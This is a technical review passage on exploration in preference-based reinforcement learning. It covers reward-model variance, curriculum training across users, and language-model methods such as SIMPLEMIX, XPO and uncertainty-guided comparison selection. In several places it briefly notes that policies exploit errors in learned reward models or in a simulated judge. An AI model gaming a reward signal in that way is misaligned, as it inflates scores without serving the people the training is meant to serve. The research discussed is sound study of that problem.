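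The theorem only proves that such reward models exist. To see whether the effect matters in practice, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model. They used an existing reward model as the true reward and ranked pairs of responses with it. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own responses and responses from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. They made a sixth by dividing the true reward by 1,000 on half of the prompts, which preserves the ranking of responses to each prompt. They also rescaled all the rewards to make their variances comparable.

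| Reward used for training | Variance under the starting policy | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned, all pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned, half of the pairs from the policy | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned, no pairs from the policy | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward, shrunk on half of the prompts | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
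| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The shrunk reward improved the policy much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. This was nearly guaranteed, because the policy had almost nothing to learn from on half of the prompts. A more informative result is that, for the first couple of passes through the training schedule, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the unmodified true reward did. With longer training, the gains from learned reward models levelled off sooner and sometimes reversed, as the policy began to exploit their errors.

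After the first pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with the reward model's variance and −0.28 with its accuracy on the policy's own responses. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. Each figure comes from only a handful of reward models. In four other versions of the experiment, the correlation for variance alone was between 0.26 and 0.41, and the combined measure had a higher correlation each time. Variance therefore seems useful alongside accuracy, but not as a replacement for it.

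In the table, the more pairs came from the policy itself, the better the reward model separated the responses the policy was likely to give. This also supports QPA's choice to have people compare recent behaviour. But when the policy had first had supervised training on UltraFeedback responses, the variance was similar for all five mixtures, presumably because its responses already resembled those in the dataset.

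Multiplying all the rewards by a large number increases their variance but does little to help. When the true gradient is tiny, sampling noise dominates the estimate, and scaling up the rewards amplifies the noise along with the gradient. In preliminary tests, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the trends.

### Why the best reward model depends on the starting policy

Suppose two outputs, A and B, are equally good. One reward model gives A a reward of 1 and everything else −1, and another does the same for B. If a policy produces A with probability 0.1 and B with probability 0.001, the standard deviation of its reward, σ, is 0.6 under the first reward model and 0.06 under the second. The first will train this policy much faster, but the second would be faster if the two probabilities were swapped. Razin and colleagues prove more generally that either reward model can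 train a policy arbitrarily slowly, depending on where the policy starts.

They also trained six language models with each of four public reward models. The columns below order the reward models by score on RewardBench, an accuracy-based benchmark, from 90.9 on the left to 65.4 on the right. Each entry is the average gain in true reward over three runs.

| Starting policy | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | RM-Gemma-2B |
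|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

A different reward model was best for each of the three smaller policies. For the three larger ones, the reward model with the highest benchmark score was always best, although its lead in the last row is too small to mean much. The benchmark ranking was therefore a better guide than the theorem alone might suggest. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies and produced the largest gains in its own learned reward, but never the largest gain in true reward. High variance makes a policy learn quickly from a reward model's errors as well as from its accurate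 rewards.

### Starting from policies trained for other users

If the starting policy matters this much, training that gets stuck might go better from a different starting policy. Kim and Choi (2026) test this in *To Go Far, Go Together*, using simulations where many users want different things from the same robot. In the one-dimensional tasks, each user wants HalfCheetah or Hopper, a one-legged robot, to move at a particular speed. In the two-dimensional tasks, users also care about HalfCheetah's energy use or Hopper's height.

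A user's satisfaction at each step depends on how far the robot is from the target. In one dimension, with speed x and target speed c, it is

$$g(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{(x-c)^2}{\eta^2 b}\right)$$

where η and b set the user's tolerance. If both are 1, missing the target by 1 gives a satisfaction of 0.37, missing it by 2 gives 0.02, and missing it by 4 gives about 0.0000001. A robot that can barely move earns almost nothing from a user who wants it to run fast, whatever it tries. These robots choose continuous forces, so the softmax formula doesn't apply directly, but a similar bound does. The gradient is at most σ multiplied by a factor that depends on how the policy's parameters affect its actions.

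Kim and Choi trained ten policies with a range of target speeds, saved each at nine points during training, and cut their rollouts into 25-step segments. They also added segments of random actions. A script then compared pairs of segments on behalf of each user. Every user's reward model had to reach at least 90% accuracy on held-out comparisons before it was used to train a policy.

The ordinary method then trains a separate policy for each user, starting each from the same randomly initialised policy. A second version adds a novelty bonus, random network distillation. One network learns to predict a fixed network's outputs on the states the robot visits. Its predictions are poor in unfamiliar states, and the policy receives a bonus for those errors.

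CurriPO, the method Kim and Choi propose, keeps a growing collection of saved policies, called checkpoints, and repeats four steps:

1. It runs each checkpoint briefly and scores it under every user's reward model. The score is the share of segments in the original data that the reward model ranks lower.
2. It finds the best score that any checkpoint achieves for each user. It ignores users whose best score is below 0.6 and picks the one with the lowest score among the rest.
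3. It copies the checkpoint that scored best for this user and trains it on the user's reward model for 400,000 steps, with a penalty for moving too far from the copied policy.
4. It adds the result to the collection.

The process stops when every user has a score of at least 0.9 or the training budget runs out. Each user then gets the checkpoint that their own reward model scores highest. Because of the 0.6 threshold, CurriPO begins with users whose preferences are already achievable. A policy trained for someone who wants a moderate speed can later become the starting point for someone who wants a high one.

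### What freed the policies

The table gives the average true satisfaction, on a scale from 0 to 1, over three random seeds. The last three rows show results for CurriPO with parts removed. "Single chain" always continues from the latest checkpoint and never returns to a user, "no second attempts" trains on each user's reward model only once, and "no penalty" lets a policy move freely from its starting point.

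| Method | HalfCheetah, speed, 12 users | Hopper, speed and height, 12 users | HalfCheetah, speed, 100 users | Hopper, speed and height, 100 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.341 | 0.175 | 0.352 | 0.142 |
| With novelty bonus | 0.388 | 0.157 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| CurriPO | 0.514 | 0.328 | 0.512 | 0.280 |
| Single chain | 0.389 | 0.157 | 0.311 | 0.169 |
| No second attempts | 0.514 | 0.304 | 0.492 | 0.276 |
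| No penalty | 0.244 | 0.320 | 0.510 | 0.211 |

The first three methods used identical, frozen reward models, so better comparisons can't explain the difference in their results. The difference is clearest for a HalfCheetah user who wants a speed of 5. Ordinary training left this user's satisfaction at 0.001 after 3.2 million steps, while CurriPO reached 0.445. The varied comparisons had evidently produced a reward model that could guide a policy to this speed from a suitable start, but not from a random one.

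Kim and Choi tested four tasks at two population sizes, each with a perfect judge and with one that made several kinds of error, for a total of 16 settings. CurriPO had the highest average in every setting. The novelty bonus raised satisfaction in eight settings and lowered it in the other eight, and the average change was almost exactly zero. This result is evidence against using this bonus at one fixed weight, but it doesn't show that exploration in general is unhelpful.

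A small part of CurriPO's advantage comes from letting users choose among policies trained for other people. When Kim and Choi gave the ordinary method the same choice, its average for 12 users rose from 0.341 to 0.364 in the HalfCheetah speed task and from 0.175 to 0.185 in the Hopper task.

The order of training matters more. When Kim and Choi shuffled the sequence of users that had led CurriPO to each difficult speed, satisfaction at a speed of 5 fell from 0.445 to 0.128. That is still far above the 0.001 from ordinary training, so starting from another user's policy helped even in a poor order. Removing the threshold of 0.6, so that CurriPO always picked the user with the lowest score, reduced average satisfaction with 100 users from 0.365 to 0.208.

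The single-chain results suggest that returning to older checkpoints is important, since the latest policy may suit the next user badly. Second attempts made little difference on average, but in some cases training on the same reward model lowered a user's true satisfaction from one starting point and raised it substantially from another.

CurriPO still served some users badly. With 12 users, the lowest individual satisfaction in the HalfCheetah speed task rose from 0.018 to 0.348, but in the two-dimensional Hopper task it rose only from 0.014 to 0.037. The experiments used three seeds, which is too few to trust the smaller differences in the table. Every user was a script with a clearly defined target, which real people may not have.

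It is also uncertain whether low variance held the ordinary policies back. The penalty for moving away from the starting point made a large difference in the HalfCheetah task with 12 users, but such a penalty can also keep a policy away from states that the reward model overrates. Measuring σ for each user's reward model under the random starting policy would show whether the worst-served users have the flattest rewards.

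Starting each user's training from the existing checkpoint that their reward model scores highest would be simpler and might work as well. The ten policies that supplied the comparisons have 90 checkpoints between them, covering a range of speeds. This would also work for a single user, who has no neighbours to borrow policies from.

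## Language models: varying the responses that are compared

A language model writes one token at a time, so its state is the prompt plus the text so far, each action adds a token, and a complete response is a rollout. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes language models this way to apply exploration theory to them. The model can write any text, but the probability of most texts is close to zero. The judge usually compares two responses to the same prompt, and the kinds of response that the model hardly ever writes will rarely be among them.

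### Random tokens and higher temperatures

Random actions helped in some control tasks, but random tokens are useless for exploration. If a vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and 100 of them would make sense at a given point, a random token fits once in 1,000 tries. If 10% of the tokens in a 200-token response are random, about 20 of them are nonsense, and the judge learns only that garbled text is bad.

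A gentler method is to raise the sampling temperature τ, which flattens the model's own probabilities:

$$p_\tau(i) = \frac{p(i)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p(j)^{1/\tau}}$$

Raising the temperature also makes senseless tokens more likely, and a vocabulary contains many of them. Suppose ten sensible tokens are about equally likely and 100,000 senseless ones evenly share a total probability of 0.01%. At a temperature of 1, the model picks a senseless token about once in 10,000 steps. At a temperature of 2, it does so about half the time. Developers therefore often restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. For example, *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the top five when collecting comparisons.

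Prompting the model for a different answer, or using responses from other models, can also add variety. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Han and colleagues, 2025) studies tasks whose answers a program can check. Its method lets a stronger model influence the choice of tokens mainly where the policy is uncertain.

### The penalty for leaving the starting model

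Most training of language models on learned rewards includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model, π_ref. The policy π maximises

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[ r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} \right]$$

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the two models' outputs differ. The best policy for this objective multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward:

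$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose one response earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. The table shows how often the best policy gives that response.

| Starting probability | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 13% | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 0.015% | 2% | 99.8% |
| 1 in a billion | 0.000015% | 0.002% | 33% |

These figures are the same whether the extra reward is real or an error in the reward model. With β at 0.1, a false reward does almost no harm if it belongs to a response that the starting model would write once in a billion attempts. But the trained model will also almost never write a much better response that is equally rare. Weakening the penalty makes both responses more likely.

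Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that learned reward rises roughly linearly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from the initial policy. Doubling the gain in learned reward therefore takes about four times the divergence. As the policy moves further away, its responses become less like those that people compared at the start.

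### Refreshing the comparisons

Bai and colleagues dealt with this by updating their reward models and policies about once a week with fresh human feedback, and report that this improved both the data and the models efficiently. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains why a single round may not be enough. The starting model's responses mostly have low rewards, so a reward model trained on them can be unreliable on the better responses that the policy learns to write. The early comparisons in Pong had a similar gap, since they contained few examples of scoring.

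New human comparisons are expensive, so most open-source projects had stayed with fixed datasets, as Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RLHF Workflow*. Their recipe uses a preference model trained on public datasets, instead of people, to compare new answers in each round. This makes repeated rounds affordable, but the new answers can't correct errors in the preference model.

Asghari and colleagues tested a periodic scheme that collects 25,600 comparisons with one policy, then trains a new reward model and a new policy before collecting the next batch. Each new reward model learns from all the comparisons so far, including those of early, weaker responses. The HalfCheetah experiments suggested that a reward model may need such early data to guide a new policy from the start. They report that shorter periods work better, though these require more training runs.

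### Mixing two sources of responses

Repeated rounds still compare only the model's own responses. *SIMPLEMIX* (Li and Khashabi, 2025) tested adding other models' responses, using two starting models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Tulu-3-8B-SFT. The off-policy responses came from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. UltraFeedback has about 60,000 prompts, with responses from models ranging from small open ones to GPT-4. The on-policy responses came from the starting model.

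SIMPLEMIX draws responses from the two sources with equal probability and trains the model by direct preference optimization (DPO). In the UltraFeedback experiments, a large public reward model scored the responses to each prompt, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses became the winner and loser of a pair. Every method used the same number of training pairs.

The table shows how often a language model judge preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-4-turbo's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a set of general instructions. The percentages are corrected for the judge's bias towards long answers.

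| Training data or method | Tulu, UltraFeedback | Llama, UltraFeedback | Tulu, HelpSteer2 | Llama, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.52 | 24.36 | 8.52 | 24.36 |
| Other models' responses only | 14.23 | 27.87 | 14.74 | 24.81 |
| Own responses only | 15.17 | 27.28 | 15.26 | 25.09 |
| HyPO | 18.11 | 27.91 | 18.19 | 27.15 |
| DPO-Mix-P | 17.25 | 27.79 | 17.75 | 27.11 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 20.64 | 29.41 | 21.11 | 29.12 |

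HyPO compares responses from other models and uses the policy's own responses only for the penalty. DPO-Mix-P samples from blends of the current and starting models. SIMPLEMIX beat both in all four settings. Li and Khashabi report an average gain of 6.03 points over training on a single source, but that figure matches the Tulu results alone. Averaged across both models, the gain in the table is 4.5 points. On eight other benchmarks, which mostly test knowledge and common sense, SIMPLEMIX's average score was 0.35 to 1.1 points higher than that of the better single source.

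The two sources helped with different tasks. For Llama on UltraFeedback, training on its own responses gave a higher win rate than training on other models' responses in mathematics (by 5.7 points) and coding (by 7.0), but a lower one in creative writing (by 2.9) and personal recommendations (by 3.3). Differences in response length didn't explain this. Li and Khashabi also varied the proportions of the two sources, and an equal mixture did best for both models.

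### Variety without quality

Li and Khashabi then asked whether the mixture worked only because it was more varied. They generated four responses per prompt from Llama alone, either at a higher temperature or by repeatedly asking it for a different answer, and trained on the best and worst of the four. The first two rows of the table below repeat earlier results for comparison, and the last column gives the average reward of the training responses.

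| Source of the responses | AlpacaEval win rate | Average of eight benchmarks | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 24.36 | 60.88 | – |
| Own responses, temperature 0.7 | 27.28 | 62.09 | – |
| Temperature 1 | 26.94 | 60.21 | −9.44 |
| Temperature 2 | 26.77 | 59.44 | −10.56 |
| Temperature 3 | 26.18 | 58.83 | −10.77 |
| Prompts asking for variety | 21.41 | 58.27 | −10.75 |
| SIMPLEMIX | 29.41 | 63.06 | −3.39 |

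Higher temperatures lowered all three measures. Asking for variety was worse still and left the model with a lower win rate than before training. Li and Khashabi read some of the responses and found most of them varied but poor.

This is good evidence against two simple ways of adding variety, but it doesn't show that the mixture helped because of its variety, because the mixed responses also had a much higher average reward. Another experiment also suggests that quality matters. When Li and Khashabi trained on only part of UltraFeedback, choosing the pairs with the highest total reward worked better at most subset sizes than choosing the pairs whose two responses differed most. Mixing the best 40% of UltraFeedback with an equal amount of the model's own responses worked better than the unfiltered mixture.

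A fairer test of variety would compare the mixture with responses from a single outside model of the same average quality. The existing results also depend on a language model judge with known biases. Li and Khashabi caution that other training settings might change the ranking.

### What carries over from direct preference optimization

SIMPLEMIX has no separate reward model in its training loop. For a winning response y_w and a losing response y_l, DPO minimises

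$$-\log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss from the first section, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the learned reward. The language model therefore serves as its own reward model and has the same coverage problem.

However, Li and Khashabi collected the model's own responses only once, before training, so their results don't show whether a mixture would help when a policy keeps producing the same comparisons. They also didn't train a policy to maximize the output of a frozen reward model, which is how false rewards caused harm in the retraining experiments.

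Razin and colleagues' accuracy figures in the previous section are more direct evidence about separate reward models. The reward model trained on an equal mixture came within two points of the best single-source accuracy on both kinds of response, while training on one source alone lowered accuracy on the other kind by 7 to 13 points.

The two sources can also have fixed roles. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses real responses that left a user dissatisfied as the losers and fresh responses from the current policy as the winners. In its dataset of 88,920 conversations, 12% contained a sign of dissatisfaction and only 5% a sign of satisfaction. SPIN, an alternative, does the reverse, with real satisfactory responses as the winners and the policy's own as the losers.

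On WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 48.7 before training. After two rounds with about 4,000 examples, it scored 51.1 with DRIFT, 37.9 with SPIN, and 48.9 with a third method, which used the policy's own responses for both sides of each comparison. With a 14-billion-parameter model, the third method had a slightly higher AlpacaEval win rate than DRIFT after two rounds (48.3% versus 46.8%). DRIFT assumes that the new response is better than the one the user disliked. The assumption is plausible because the policy sees the user's complaint and an instruction to improve when it writes the new response, but nobody checks it.

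### Why sampling from the policy can fail

Xie and colleagues prove that drawing comparisons from the current policy can be hopelessly slow, even with only two possible responses. Online DPO samples two responses from the current policy in each round, has a judge compare them, and trains on all the comparisons so far. For any β below about 0.087, there is a starting model from which, with a probability that doesn't shrink as β does, every policy stays at least 1/8 below the best achievable objective for

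$$T \le \tfrac{1}{2}\, e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. That is about 260 rounds if β is 0.02 and 134,000 if β is 0.01. The starting model gives the better response so rarely that it never enters a comparison. Weakening the penalty allows the policy to move further in principle but doesn't tell it where to go.

Suppose the starting model gives response A with probability 0.999 and the better response, B, with probability 0.001. Nearly every pair then compares A with itself. For those pairs, the two terms in the DPO loss cancel, and the policy doesn't change.

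Exploratory preference optimization (XPO), the method Xie and colleagues propose, changes two things. One response in each pair comes from the current policy and the other, ỹ, always comes from the starting model. After t rounds, the next policy minimises

$$\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{t} \log \pi(\tilde y_i) \;-\; \sum_{(y_w,\,y_l)} \log \sigma\left( \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} \right)$$

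The second sum is the ordinary DPO loss. The first sum, weighted by α, falls when the policy gives the starting model's responses a lower probability. In the example, it lowers A's probability. Probabilities must add up to 1, so B becomes more likely until the policy produces it and the judge compares it with A. The policy keeps B if it wins, and otherwise the DPO loss lowers B's probability again.

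This is a form of optimism, the principle of acting as if untested options were as good as the evidence allows. If an option turns out not to be good, trying it still provides the missing evidence.

### The guarantee and its coverage condition

Let R_max be the largest total reward and Π the set of policies that the model can represent. With a suitable α, XPO's best policy after T rounds falls short of the optimum by at most a constant times

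$$(V_{\max} + R_{\max})\, e^{2R_{\max}} \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{cov}}\, \log(|\Pi|T/\delta)\, \log^2 T}{T}}$$

with probability at least 1 − δ. V_max limits how far any policy's log-probabilities can move from the starting model's. Quadrupling the number of rounds roughly halves the bound. The exponential factor comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, as in Zhan and colleagues' proof, and is 7.4 if R_max is 1 but about 22,000 if it is 5.

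C_cov measures how hard the possible responses are to cover:

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\, \max_{\pi \in \Pi,\, y} \frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}$$

Here μ can be any single distribution over responses. For two responses, a μ that gives each a probability of one half makes C_cov at most 2. If μ had to be the starting model, the ratio for B could reach 1/0.001 = 1,000. The guarantee therefore requires some distribution to cover what the policies might write, but that distribution doesn't have to be the starting model.

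This condition is demanding for long texts, because the general upper limit on C_cov is the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. The guarantee is useful only if the available policies are similar enough to make C_cov far smaller than this limit. It also assumes that Π contains the best policy, that the judge follows the Bradley-Terry model, and that training finds the minimum of the loss. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is hard to minimise in general, and they expect this to get harder as β shrinks, which is when exploration matters most.

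They ran Dong and colleagues' pipeline for three rounds, starting from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The control was the same procedure with α set to zero.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 9.08 | 9.4 | 73.46 |
| DPO, round 1 | 23.27 | 19.2 | 77.79 |
| DPO, round 2 | 23.68 | 20.1 | 72.10 |
| DPO, round 3 | 27.33 | 24.9 | 72.93 |
| XPO, round 1 | 22.14 | 18.7 | 76.57 |
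| XPO, round 2 | 24.65 | 23.2 | 75.51 |
| XPO, round 3 | 29.35 | 27.2 | 75.97 |
| Dong and colleagues' final model | 31.70 | 23.1 | 78.62 |

AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are chat benchmarks, and GSM8K consists of school maths problems. XPO scored about two points higher than DPO on both chat benchmarks. But Xie and colleagues warn that these scores can differ by three or four points between random seeds, so single runs can't establish that XPO's optimism term helped. Dong and colleagues used a simpler method, generating eight responses per prompt and comparing the best with the worst. Their model needed four times as many responses as XPO and scored higher on two of the three benchmarks.

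### Choosing pairs by uncertainty

XPO changes what the policy writes. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, instead change which responses the judge sees. Their system generates 100 candidate responses to each prompt with Gemini Nano, a small language model, and picks two to compare. They tested four rules:

- Passive exploration takes two responses as the language model samples them.
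- Boltzmann exploration favours responses with a high learned reward and ignores uncertainty.
- Infomax picks the pair for which the predicted probability of winning varies most across many plausible reward models.
- Double Thompson sampling, much like dueling posterior sampling, compares the favourite responses of two randomly drawn reward models, and draws again if the favourites are the same.

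The last two rules can choose very differently. Suppose two reward models, equally plausible given the comparisons so far, score four candidates as follows:

| Response | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 1 |
| C | −2 | −6 |
| D | −4 | −4 |

Infomax compares C with D because the two reward models' predictions differ more for that pair than for A and B. One model gives C an 88% chance of beating D and the other gives it 12%, while the chances of A beating B are 27% and 73%. But C and D are both bad, so their order doesn't affect the best policy. Double Thompson sampling compares B with A, the two responses that could be the best.

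A scripted judge based on a larger model, Gemini Pro, compared the responses. Double Thompson sampling needed far fewer comparisons than passive exploration to reach high performance, and it outperformed Boltzmann exploration and infomax. Estimating uncertainty therefore helped, as did using the estimates to look for good responses rather than trying to reduce all uncertainty.

The language model stayed the same throughout. To measure performance, Dwaracherla and colleagues sampled 100 responses and took the one with the highest learned reward. This tests the reward model without the complications of training a policy, but the judge can only compare responses that are among the candidates. If the language model writes some better kind of response with probability 0.001, the chance of getting at least one is 9.5% with 100 candidates and 0.2% with two passive samples.

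### A larger test with a changing policy

Asghari and colleagues continuously trained the policy while choosing which pairs of responses to compare. They used a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, up to 200,000 prompts, and a scripted judge based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, and the judge compared the pair with the most uncertain outcome, as in infomax. They updated both the reward model and the policy after every 64 comparisons.

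The uncertainty estimates came from 100 small networks attached to a shared reward model. Each network has a trained part and a fixed random part. The random parts make the networks' initial predictions differ, and only training on relevant comparisons removes these differences. This is meant to keep the predictions from converging too soon, which happened in the ordinary ensembles tested by Driss and colleagues. The networks added less than 5% to the number of parameters.

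With fewer than 20,000 comparisons, the policy matched one trained on 200,000 comparisons of the starting model's responses. Asghari and colleagues report that earlier work on active exploration achieved gains of two to five times.

The tenfold saving doesn't come from uncertainty alone. Updating the policy continuously, with random pairs from the 16 responses, already did much better than the fixed dataset, and uncertainty-guided pairs improved on that. The continuous version also needed a small change to the policy's training signal for a response Y compared with Y′:

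$$P(Y \succ Y') - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon$$

Without the small positive constant ε, performance eventually collapsed. The penalty also differed, in that it tied the policy to a moving average of its own recent versions instead of the starting model. This prevents sudden changes but lets the policy change a lot over time.

Asghari and colleagues also predict that one million comparisons with their method would match a billion with the fixed dataset, a 1,000-fold gain. That figure extends a fitted curve for the fixed dataset 5,000 times beyond its last measurement, so it is a guess that the trend continues. The measured result is also limited because the same simulated judge provided the training comparisons and the final evaluation. If a policy learned to exploit the judge's errors, its score would still rise. Tests with people would show how much the method reduces the number of comparisons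 needed when the judge is not simulated.

In one example, the prompt asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative. Under the selection rule, the least informative pair of responses was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral." Two random samples from a confident language model will often resemble the first pair, and a judge's choice between them provides almost no information for training the reward model.

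### Varied behaviour from an uncertain reward

A policy that always gives the response with the highest average reward soon stops producing alternatives. An entropy bonus prevents this but also keeps some probability on responses that are plainly bad. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, propose to make variety follow from doubt about the reward. Their method, ROSA, draws n responses from the policy and a reward function R from a set of plausible ones, and maximises

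$$\mathbb{E}_{R}\; \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\dots,y_n \sim \pi}\left[ \max_i R(y_i) \right]$$

Suppose there is a 60% chance that only response A is good and a 40% chance that only B is. A policy that maximises the average reward always answers A and is right 60% of the time. Under ROSA with n = 2, a policy that gives A with probability p scores

$$0.6\left(1-(1-p)^2\right) + 0.4\left(1-p^2\right)$$

This reaches a maximum of 0.76 at p = 0.6, whereas always answering A gives 0.6. With n = 5, the best p falls to 0.53. A third response that is bad under both reward functions gets a probability of zero.

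Averaging reward functions can remove the training signal entirely. In one experiment, a small network wrote lists of integers, and two equally likely reward functions scored the lists in opposite ways, one rewarding even numbers where the other rewarded odd ones. Their average was always zero, so the network learned nothing from ordinary training. With ROSA, it learned to produce both kinds of list.

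GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Gemma 2B on maths problems with eight judges, of which only six, three or one had the right answer. ROSA performed better than ordinary training despite the wrong judges. It also beat two conservative ways of combining the judges' rewards, which were taking the lowest reward and subtracting the standard deviation from the mean. On a separate set of harder problems, it was more likely to produce at least one correct answer in several attempts, a measure that favours policies with varied answers. ROSA can protect against an error only if some of the plausible reward functions don't share it.

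GX-Chen and colleagues used fixed reward functions and collected no new comparisons from the varied policy, so they didn't test it in an RLHF loop. In such a loop, the policy would keep producing the responses on which the reward models disagree. A judge could settle the disagreement, and the policy could then drop the responses the judge rejected. ROSA would do little for a response that every reward model undervalues, since training wouldn't encourage the policy to produce it.
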